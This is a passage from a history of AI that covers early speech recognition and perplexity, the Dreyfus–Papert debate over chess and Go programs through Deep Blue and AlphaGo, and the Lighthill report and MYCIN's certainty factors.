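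Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office at ARPA, as DARPA was then called, started a speech recognition project in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, persuaded him to reduce this to 1,000 words from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using an artificial grammar on a restricted subject. According to KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*, the other main targets were to misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences, counting only errors that would lead to the wrong action, and to take no more than a few times as long as the speaker.

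Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest. It stored every sentence the grammar allowed as a network of paths. It cut speech into segments of about a twentieth of a second, compared each with 98 stored sounds, and followed only the most promising paths through the network, a technique called beam search. Harpy could never produce a sentence outside the grammar, which made the job far easier, as McCarthy had anticipated in his third point.

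In 1976 Harpy interpreted 95% of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. IEEE gives 74% for Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, and 44% and 24% for the systems from two other contractors. Harpy would easily have kept up with the speaker on the computer assumed in the target, which ran 100 million instructions per second. It took 80 times as long as the speaker on a computer that ran only 0.35 million, so it needed 80 × 0.35 = 28 million instructions for each second of speech.

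People who knew the project well still disagreed about whether it had succeeded. Its managers had not settled the details of the tests beforehand, and some researchers, including managers at the agency, believed it had missed its objectives. The agency dropped the planned five-year follow-up. Jelinek, who attended the project's meetings for IBM, put "met its goals" in quotation marks. Spicer and the National Research Council name Harpy as the winner, but Jelinek called Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, clearly the best. James and Janet Baker had built Dragon as graduate students, using the kind of statistics Jelinek's group preferred. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped its transition probabilities. It met the published targets, but Dragon's statistical approach lasted longer.

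### Probabilities in place of rules

IBM's project began in 1972, and Jelinek took charge of it that summer. He recalled that the company worried computers would soon be fast enough for everybody and customers would stop buying better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing.

His group's statistical method, which it later applied to translation, used hidden Markov models to connect words with sounds. IBM's equipment turned each hundredth of a second of speech into one of 200 labels. The model of a word is a chain of states, roughly one for each sound. At every step, the model produces a label, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then either stays in that state or moves to the next. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the labels and has to calculate which states probably produced them.

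Here is an example with invented numbers and only two labels, hiss and hum. The "s" state produces a hiss 80% of the time, and the "o" state produces a hum 90% of the time. Staying and moving on are equally likely. The program receives hiss, hiss, hum. The word "so" could have produced this in two ways:

- two steps of "s" and one of "o": 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.144
- one step of "s" and two of "o": 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.018

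The total is 0.162. The word "oh" has only the "o" state and gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00225, so the program chooses "so", whose total is 72 times as large. If someone speaks slowly, the model stays in each state for longer. The program estimates the probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to write down what an "s" sounds like. With recordings of many people, it can allow for many voices. In 1987 Kai-Fu Lee at Carnegie Mellon combined these models with Harpy's beam search in Sphinx, the first system to recognise continuous speech without training on each new speaker. Sphinx dealt with Audrey's problem, at least for speakers who resembled those in the recordings.

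The group also needed to know which words were likely to follow which. One of its linguists, Stan Petrick, told the others not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, and they used trigrams, as they later did for translation. Simple counts have a serious flaw here. If someone says three words that never occurred together in the training text, the count is zero, and the recogniser is bound to make a mistake. IBM therefore mixed three estimates:

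P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in the training text, and the weights λ add up to 1. For example, the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A word might never follow this pair in the training text, but follow the second word of the pair 2% of the time and make up 0.1% of all the text. Its probability is then 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061 instead of zero.

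The number of words in the vocabulary says little about how hard a recognition task is. What matters more is how many words could plausibly come next, and Jelinek's group invented a measure of this, perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H

where H is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. Digits in random order have a perplexity of 10, since there are always ten equally likely choices. Perplexity is not an ordinary average. Suppose that a grammar allows 1 word at one point and 99 at the next. The ordinary average is 50. But there are only 99 possible pairs, about as many as if there had been ten choices each time, so the perplexity is about 10. ARPA's contractors used the ordinary average, which Jelinek called a "false measure" because it made their task look harder.

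Jelinek put the perplexity of IBM's first test grammar at about 7 and that of ARPA's at 2, though I would not rely on the second figure. At those values, a ten-word sentence has about 280 million possibilities under IBM's grammar and about a thousand under ARPA's.

Jelinek had led a rival group and was speaking more than thirty years later. He also called the ARPA grammar "Resource Management", a name that other accounts give to a 1980s test. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reports a perplexity of 60 for that test with its usual grammar.

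In about 1978 IBM switched from artificial grammars to sentences from its own business correspondence. It planned for the resulting system, Tangora, to recognize 5,000 words in near real time by 1984, and met that deadline. Users still had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices.

### Tests that a sponsor could trust

DARPA resumed large-scale work on speech recognition in 1984. After the quarrel over Harpy, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to measure success. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme there in 1986, made this agreed measurement central to the work. Every group trained its system on the same recordings and was tested on the same new ones, and a program scored the results. In the tests from March 1987 to June 1990, the groups had only a few days to return their answers.

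Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On the Resource Management test, which consisted of questions to a naval database, the best rate fell from roughly 20% to 3.6% in about four years.

Liberman explains that this brought the money back because sponsors could see steady progress long before there was a product to sell, and no longer had to trust a demonstration or the enthusiasm of the person giving it. Researchers complained at first that the constant testing was like going back to kindergarten, but they could now tell which ideas worked, and they quickly copied the ones that did. The testing was a good answer to Pierce's complaint about standards, and it did not require anyone to settle the scientific claim. However, the National Research Council notes that it may have narrowed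 the range of approaches researchers tried.

### Machines and people on the same recordings

Lippmann collected the best machine results of the 1990s and compared them with those of human listeners.

| Material | Machine word error rate | Human word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naval database questions, read aloud | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, read into a good microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Business news, read into a cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
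| Telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |

The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the first comes from a single listener and those for business news come from a majority vote among three people. But the gaps are too large for this to matter much. Casual speech was a particular problem. One recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in conversation and 28.8% when the same speakers read out a transcript of what they had said.

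The gap closed after about 2010, when researchers replaced part of the hidden Markov system with neural networks. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, also attribute much of the improvement to data and computing power. By then developers could train on thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text. Spicer dates human-level performance, an error rate of about 5%, to 2017, on the same collection of telephone conversations where machines had once had an error rate of 43%. Microsoft and IBM measured professional transcribers at between 5% and 6% on that collection, a little worse than Lippmann's 4%, so whether machines had fully matched people depended on which people they were compared with.

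Machines have since become more accurate than people on some easy material. In 2025 the best systems got fewer than 2% of words wrong in clear audiobook recordings. Ten years earlier, researchers at Baidu had measured a human error rate of nearly 6% on such recordings. In meetings, where people interrupt and talk over each other, the best systems still got about 10% of words wrong, even with a microphone close to each speaker. Background noise and distant microphones increase errors further. Accuracy also varies with accent and dialect. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies in 2020 and found average error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Most of the world's languages have had far less attention than English.

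### How much knowledge did it take?

Pierce thought that people follow speech mainly by guessing from what they know. Lippmann's evidence suggests that he underrated how well they hear. In one experiment, listeners got only 2% of the inserted words wrong in sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where context hardly helps. On a task with a similar vocabulary, a good recogniser got 17% wrong without information about word order and 3.6% wrong with it. The machines of the time relied on context to make up for being poor at recognising sounds.

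Other experiments support Pierce. Dutch listeners got 7.4% of words wrong in English newspaper sentences, compared with 2.6% for native speakers, which fits his story about the train. When researchers played short excerpts from recorded conversations, listeners missed about 45% of the words in 0.3-second excerpts but only 5% in 2-second ones. Some of that improvement probably came from listeners getting used to the voice. Context seems to matter most in casual speech, which is also where machines took longest to catch up.

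Huang and colleagues recall that people in the early 1970s expected to need breakthroughs in artificial intelligence before recognisers could use higher-level knowledge. Useful dictation arrived without those breakthroughs. In 1997 Dragon Systems, the Bakers' company, released a $695 program that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, after 45 minutes of training on the user's voice. Systems of that period typically relied on trigrams, and people guessing the next word in a game beat trigrams by a factor of three or more in perplexity. So a machine with much less than a native speaker's knowledge could take dictation. The program was not a general phonetic typewriter, since it needed one cooperative speaker.

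The systems of 2017 came much closer to what Pierce had in mind, because they could transcribe casual conversations between strangers. They had learned a great deal about which words go together, but they could not have taken part in those conversations. This is strong evidence against Pierce's view that speech recognition required intelligence. His view that it required knowledge of language has held up better, because recognisers improved as they learned more about language, though better modelling of the sounds also helped.

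Pierce described how people mistakenly hear words that their memory supplies, and newer systems can make a similar mistake. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, generates its transcript one piece at a time, much as a language model does. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said.

### Church's defence of Pierce

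Kenneth Church was an unlikely defender of Pierce, because he had helped to bring statistical methods back into language research in the 1980s. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) complained that textbooks had dropped Pierce's objections without answering them. Pierce had objected that neither demonstrations nor accuracy figures show whether a system is useful, and that matching patterns can produce impressive behaviour without adding to scientific understanding. Church pointed out that even a 1993 defence of the field had admitted that error rates were much higher in real conditions than in the laboratory.

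Church took Pierce to want peer review for science and a business case for applied work. Church thought the business case for speech recognition and machine translation was still unproven in 2011. After decades of investment, neither had produced a "killer app", which he defined as something that almost everyone would use almost every day.

Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone that same month. Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014, and dictation and automatic captions are now ordinary features of phones and video calls. In 2021 Microsoft agreed to pay $19.7 billion for Nuance, which had taken over Dragon's software. Translation is built into web browsers and phones. Speech recognition and translation may still not meet Church's definition, since probably neither is used by almost everyone almost every day, but the business case that Pierce could not see in 1969 now exists.

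Sales do not answer the objection about science, because a company can sell an excellent recogniser without learning how people understand speech. Liberman replies that Pierce was wrong to expect science to come before engineering, since engineers have now built tools that let scientists study more speech than anyone could have examined by ear.

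## What did weak chess and Go programs show about machines?

In August 1964 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, gave an informal talk at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military. The written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists who had made quicksilver and expected gold. Dreyfus reviewed their work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and thought it kept running into unexpected difficulties, usually after an early success. Chess was a tempting target for criticism because Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

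The programs' record was poor. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. A year later an IBM program played on a full-sized board. Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw then wrote a more elaborate program, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. In Dreyfus's view, the only progress in nine years of work was that programs now played badly on a full-sized board instead of a small one.

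Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, so Dreyfus needed to explain why a method that worked for checkers was failing at chess.

### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus started from a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works out what would happen if he pushed a pawn. Dreyfus agreed that computers could do the second step, which he called "counting out," but he asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, which seemed to Dreyfus far too few for a search of the whole board. He thought the rest of the board influences players without their attending to it and draws their eyes to the place that matters. He called this "zeroing in" and attributed it to fringe consciousness,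 the marginal awareness people have of a ticking clock until it stops.

Dreyfus also thought that only people could tell the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned its solutions to logic puzzles by ignoring minor details at first. The programmers had sorted its twelve rules for changing a formula in advance, into eight that made important changes and four that did not. In Dreyfus's view, this sorting was the step that required insight, and the programmers had done it for the program.

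The last ability on Dreyfus's list was tolerance of ambiguity. A child in a crowd and a fellow scientist at Los Alamos would take "Stand near me" to mean different distances, and neither would need a definition of "near". His chess example was whether a piece is in danger. That depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a capture would allow a forced mate, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He argued that a program with a crude definition of danger would play crudely, and that refining the definition would eventually send the program into a loop, making its limits "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

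Dreyfus used these abilities to sort intelligent activities into four classes:

| Class | Example from games | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | "Geography", where each country's name starts with the last letter of the one before | Yes |
| Activity that depends on unstated context | Riddles | No |
| Simple formal systems | Nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers | Yes |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Only to a small extent |

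Chess and Go have exact rules but too many possible continuations for a machine to try them all. Dreyfus thought programmers would therefore have to copy human judgement, which he believed digital computers could not reproduce. He wrote that significant progress on riddles, chess and Go "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

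### What Dreyfus said, and the game he lost

Later accounts give Dreyfus a cruder claim than the one he made in his RAND paper. In *MacHack Attack*, a history posted on Chess.com, billwall writes that Dreyfus asserted no program could beat even a ten-year-old child. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, an article on an anthropology blog, attributes a similar belief to him. In the RAND paper he only reported the 1960 game. His sentence about the state of the art in 1965, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", makes no claim about later programs. He even thought a person who did the zeroing in and had a machine do the counting out would be "a formidable opponent".

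In November 1966 Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, began writing a chess program called Mac Hack. According to billwall, his adviser Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had told him there was little hope of progress. Mac Hack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, in January 1967. That spring it beat a player rated 1510, and by the end of 1968 its own rating was 1529, about average for the US Chess Federation.

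Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack in 1967. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger" between two "woodpushers", chess slang for weak players. Dreyfus found a move that threatened the program's queen, but the program kept giving check until it could force an exchange of queens, and eventually checkmated him. *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, an online collection of the program's games, lists the game as a loss for Dreyfus in 37 moves.

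An AI newsletter printed the game beside Dreyfus's line about amateur chess. He objected that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That was a fair defence of the line, but he had also predicted in his paper that significant progress would need a different kind of computer.

Mac Hack's win over Dreyfus proves little. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and a chess coach who annotated the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) considers him "simply a beginner". Even an opponent of equal strength would beat him about half the time. Mac Hack's tournament results are much better evidence, and they show that it played like a middling club player. The child's victory in 1960 was equally weak evidence for the other side, since it was one game against a program that still had bugs.

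### Papert's reply

Papert's draft memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968) was at least as rude as Dreyfus had been. Some of its arguments were very good.

Papert disputed the line Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore every possibility to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. Twenty moves of checkers then give 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about 2,500 years to choose a move. Samuel's checkers program could not have worked that way, so checkers differed from chess only in degree and did not belong to a class of games that computers can simply calculate.

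Computers were getting faster, and Papert complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do. Turing had made the same point about storage in 1950. Papert also thought the early chess programs had played too few games for anyone to find their bugs, so their results were little evidence about the ideas behind them.

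Papert answered the loop about danger by pointing out that programmers often define a thing in terms of itself. For example, the factorial of a number n (for 4, this is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. Each step uses a smaller number, so the calculation ends when it reaches 0. Papert accused Dreyfus of declaring a procedure impossible because he could not think how to carry it out.

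His most general objection was that people's impressions of how they think do not determine how a machine must reach the same result. This was a logical point and did not show that any machine would play chess well. In 1972 Dreyfus could still write that Mac Hack, which had lost all its tournament games for two years, seemed to have reached "a point of saturation". The book was reissued with new introductions as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992).

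### Searching deeper

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on. Each move by one side adds a level, called a ply. At the end of each line of moves, the program scores the position, mostly by adding up the values of the pieces, such as 1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

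Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work without changing the answer. If the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that another move lets the opponent win its queen, it can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 729 million lines six plies deep. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 54,000 of them.

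Mac Hack also used a riskier kind of pruning. It considered only the most plausible moves: 15 at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth. That left 127,575 lines out of about 24 million, but if the best move did not look plausible, the program never examined it. Selecting moves this way was an attempt at something like zeroing in. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University abandoned the method in their program Chess 4.0, which examined every legal move to a fixed depth. Its successor, Chess 4.5, won the Minnesota Open in February 1977 against strong amateurs.

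Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how search depth affected playing strength by having versions of his chess program Belle play each other at different depths. Each added ply raised the program's rating by about 200 points on average, with smaller gains at greater depths. A player who is 200 points stronger can expect to score about 76%. Games between near-identical programs probably exaggerate the gain against people, but deeper search clearly made the program stronger, and faster computers could search deeper.

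Searching deeper also removed much of the difficulty of defining danger. A program does not need a complete definition if it can play out the captures and count the pieces that remain.

In response to the new results, Dreyfus wrote in 1979 that a world champion program was possible in principle. He now grouped chess with the tasks that suited computers, because everything relevant to the game is fixed in advance. He stressed that a master looked at fewer than 100 positions and still played far better than Chess 4.5, which looked at around 3 million. He also thought programs could not look much further ahead than the six or seven plies they had already reached unless someone found better ways of searching the tree.

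Dreyfus allowed for the exponential growth of the chess search tree but overlooked that computing power was growing exponentially too. His own figures show how faster computers could overcome the problem. With good pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. Searching twelve plies instead of seven therefore takes 6⁵, or 7,776, times as many positions, which is about 23 billion if we start from 3 million. IBM's Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, and typically searched about twelve plies, with some lines going much deeper.

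Chess experts misjudged it too. David Levy, a British international master, bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1984 he beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0. *Mindless Machines*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart (1984), quotes his conclusion that a world champion's defeat was "a lot further away than I thought". Levy advised programmers to study how human masters think. In 1989 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0 using a very fast search.

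In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The match alone does not establish that Deep Blue was the better player, because six games are a small sample and Kasparov resigned one of them in a position that later analysis showed to be drawn. Later programs removed the doubt about whether a machine could outplay a world champion. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

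The brothers had also claimed that no program using rules taken from experts would ever surpass those experts. Deep Blue is a counterexample if we take the claim literally, since grandmasters had helped IBM write the rules it used to score positions. The brothers had overlooked that modest rules could produce excellent play when a machine applied them to billions of positions. Their description of human expertise may still be accurate, but they could not infer from it how well a machine could play by other means.

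### Why Go looked safe

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 plies, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. The number of possible lines of play is therefore roughly

- chess: 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³
- Go: 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰

No computer can search either tree to the end, so the work needed to look a little further ahead matters more than the tree's total size. Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go (the square root of 250). Searching twelve plies means examining about 2 billion positions in chess and 280 trillion in Go.

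Scoring a position was an even harder problem. Every stone in Go has the same value and players capture few of them, so a program can tell little about who is winning by counting stones. A group that looks secure may already be doomed by a fight that will reach it fifty moves later. Strong players can often judge this at a glance, but nobody managed to turn their judgement into rules that were both fast and reliable. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur and Go programmer, gave the program Many Faces of Go a head start of 29 stones and still won.

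In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, George Johnson's *New York Times* article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut added that it might take even longer, and that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat all existing programs in a few months. That the programs were so easy to beat was good evidence that they were weak, but it gave no way to estimate how long they would stay weak.

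### Judging a position by playing it out

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom found a way to score positions without hand-written rules, using a method now known as Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and records who wins. A single playout is very weak evidence, but if White wins 7,000 of 10,000 playouts from a position, White is probably ahead.

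The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. It follows the tree from the current position, choosing at each point a move that has done well or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays the game out from there.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move on the path.

A common rule for the first step, published the same year by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, chooses the move with the highest value of

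w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is how often the program has tried the move, w is how many of those tries it won, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c controls how strongly the program favors moves it has tried less often. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 tries. Move A has won 48 of 80, and move B has won 10 of 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record. If B keeps losing, its score falls and the program returns to A. As a result, the tree grows deepest along the most promising lines.

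The programs improved quickly. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that the same brute force Deep Blue used could produce a Go machine of world champion level within ten years. Coulom was more cautious. In 2014, after his program Crazy Stone had used a four-stone head start to beat a professional, he told *Wired* that a win without a head start was "maybe ten years" away.

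### AlphaGo

It took two. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described how they built it.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from online games between strong players. The network assigned a probability to each possible move in a position, and the move it rated most probable matched the human player's choice 57% of the time. The developers then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to give higher probabilities to moves from games it won. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

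Next they used self-play to produce another 30 million positions, each from a different game. On these they trained a "value network" to predict the winner from the position alone, a quick judgement that nobody had been able to write as rules.

During a game, AlphaGo's search used the policy network to choose which moves to focus on. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. If the value network gave a 60% chance of winning and the playout ended in a loss, the position scored 30%. The search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated people, than with the stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

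AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so Hsu was wrong about the method, though he had the date right. AlphaGo's policy network did something very like the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus had described. Dreyfus was nearly right about what strong Go requires, but wrong that a digital computer could not do it.

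Dreyfus had first described a lasting limit of digital computers, but he had already narrowed his claim by then. In 1992 he directed his criticism at programs built from facts and rules, and he welcomed neural networks, which researchers were simulating on digital computers. He called his work since 1965 "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that the rule-based approach would fail.

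### Did the trend contradict the forecasts?

Go has a convenient measure of progress, because a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. These are some of the best-known games and matches:

| Date | Program and opponent | Program's head start | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go v. Martin Müller | 29 stones | Human |
| August 2008 | MoGo v. Kim Myungwan | 9 stones | Program |
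| March 2012 | Zen v. Takemiya Masaki | 4 stones | Program |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone v. Yoda Norimoto | 4 stones | Program |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo v. Fan Hui | None | Program |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol | None | Program |

The head start fell by five stones between 2008 and 2012, in about three and a half years. At that rate it would have reached zero in early 2015. Progress then seemed to stall, and a line drawn from 2008 to 2014 reaches zero only in late 2018. On either projection, a wait of a hundred years was very hard to defend, and even Coulom's estimate of ten years looked long.

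These trend lines are rough. The results come from single games, some of the professionals were past their best, and the last handicap stones may be harder to remove than the first. AlphaGo also had far more hardware than its predecessors. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo arrived somewhat ahead of the longer trend, so anyone relying on that trend would still have predicted it too late, but by a few years instead of several decades.

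Hut did not have this evidence in 1997, when programs were improving slowly and nobody had applied Monte Carlo tree search to Go. His forecast was wrong because it depended on nobody finding a better method for a century.

### Champions that could do nothing else

Some optimists made a different mistake about chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue was such a machine, but it could not play checkers or read a sentence. Work on computer chess produced excellent chess programs and better search methods, but very little that helped computers hold a conversation.

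Dreyfus had warned about this in 1965. He wrote that if any movement towards the goal counted as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. His 1979 explanation also held up well: a chess program's designers know in advance what can matter, while someone following a conversation has to work out what matters as it goes. Papert did not expect general intelligence from chess either. In 1968 he compared a program that did only one thing well to an idiot savant, and he thought a truly intelligent system would need a lot of knowledge.

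Even at Go, the best programs were less consistently strong than they looked. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a freely available program much stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late, though a competent amateur would have seen it in time. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat another top program in 14 games out of 15.

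AlphaGo's methods were used more widely than Deep Blue's. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human games to copy, although it needed a separately trained network for each. The much broader abilities of language models came mainly from training on huge amounts of text. Developers then improved the models with reinforcement learning, the kind of trial and error that AlphaGo used when playing against itself.

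## Did expert systems show that expertise cannot be automated?

In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, but most had lost interest by the early 1990s. Many people concluded that a specialist's knowledge could not be put into a machine. The argument began before the boom, with a report on whether Britain should pay for AI research.

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and it asked an outsider for his opinion. James Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey in early 1973, along with several replies. Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, sorted the field into three categories:

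- A, advanced automation: machines that replace people at specific jobs, such as reading handwriting, translating or working out chemical structures.
- B, building robots: programs that mimic human abilities in a small artificial setting, such as a table of toy blocks, without doing useful work. Lighthill also called this a "bridge" between the other two.
- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system: models that help biologists and psychologists understand brains.

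Lighthill found the progress in A and C respectable but disappointing. He thought B had failed, and that without B, AI was not really one field.

He blamed many of the disappointments on what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has to find which of its facts, taken together, solve a problem. Each fact can be included or left out, so n facts give 2ⁿ combinations. At a million combinations a second, checking them all takes about a millisecond for ten facts, 18 minutes for thirty and 36 years for fifty. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more facts in the same time.

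Programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion if people gave them detailed knowledge of the problem. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. But he thought the intelligence in such programs came from the people who wrote them. He wrote that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever", and reported a common view that it was unrealistic to expect one in the 20th century.

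That forecast was correct, and Lighthill refused to speculate about anything later than 2000. Some of his narrower judgements were less accurate. He wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten amounts on cheques.

### McCarthy's reply and the money

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that Lighthill's categories had no place for the field's main scientific work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was an animal, a person or a machine. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made a similar point in a reply that the council printed with the report, and suggested that category B should stand for basic research.

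McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and developed many ways to reduce it. One is to divide a problem into parts that hardly affect each other. If the fifty facts fall into five separate groups of ten, the program has to check only 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 combinations, which takes about five milliseconds. The explosion therefore limits blind search but does not rule out a program that can find such divisions, although finding them may be difficult.

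McCarthy also admitted that the field had faults. Too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Others invented a general scheme for intelligence and published forecasts that did not come true.

An introduction to a later reprint of Lighthill's report blames it for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a history according to which the government ended support in all but two universities. Lighthill had proposed no detailed cuts and had expected substantial progress in categories A and C. He left out a summary because he thought the report would be valuable only to people who read all of it.

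According to the National Research Council, the report helped move US defence money out of robotics and into projects with a military purpose. However, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the number of AI researchers grew steadily through the 1970s and that the "first AI winter" never happened. The loss of confidence in Britain is better documented than a worldwide collapse.

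### One rule, from question to conclusion

Expert systems followed the approach that Lighthill had praised in DENDRAL. Stanford researchers began the best known of them, MYCIN, in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 450 rules, and a typical one, in plain English, reads:

*If the organism is gram-positive, and it is round, and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

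Gram-positive bacteria are those that keep a certain dye in a laboratory test. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, the specialists' estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

MYCIN worked backwards from what it needed to find out. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that ended in an identification and then checked their conditions, asking the doctor for anything it could not work out from other rules. Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is gram-positive and round, but only 0.8 certain that it grows in chains. MYCIN took the weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's own number:

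0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Suppose another rule, about where in the body the infection started, also points to a streptococcus, with a strength of 0.3. MYCIN used the second rule to close part of the remaining gap to certainty:

0.56 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.69

MYCIN did the same for other organisms. It then used further rules to choose drugs that would treat all the likely ones, allowing for the patient's age and allergies. If the doctor asked why MYCIN needed a piece of information, it displayed the rule it was using.

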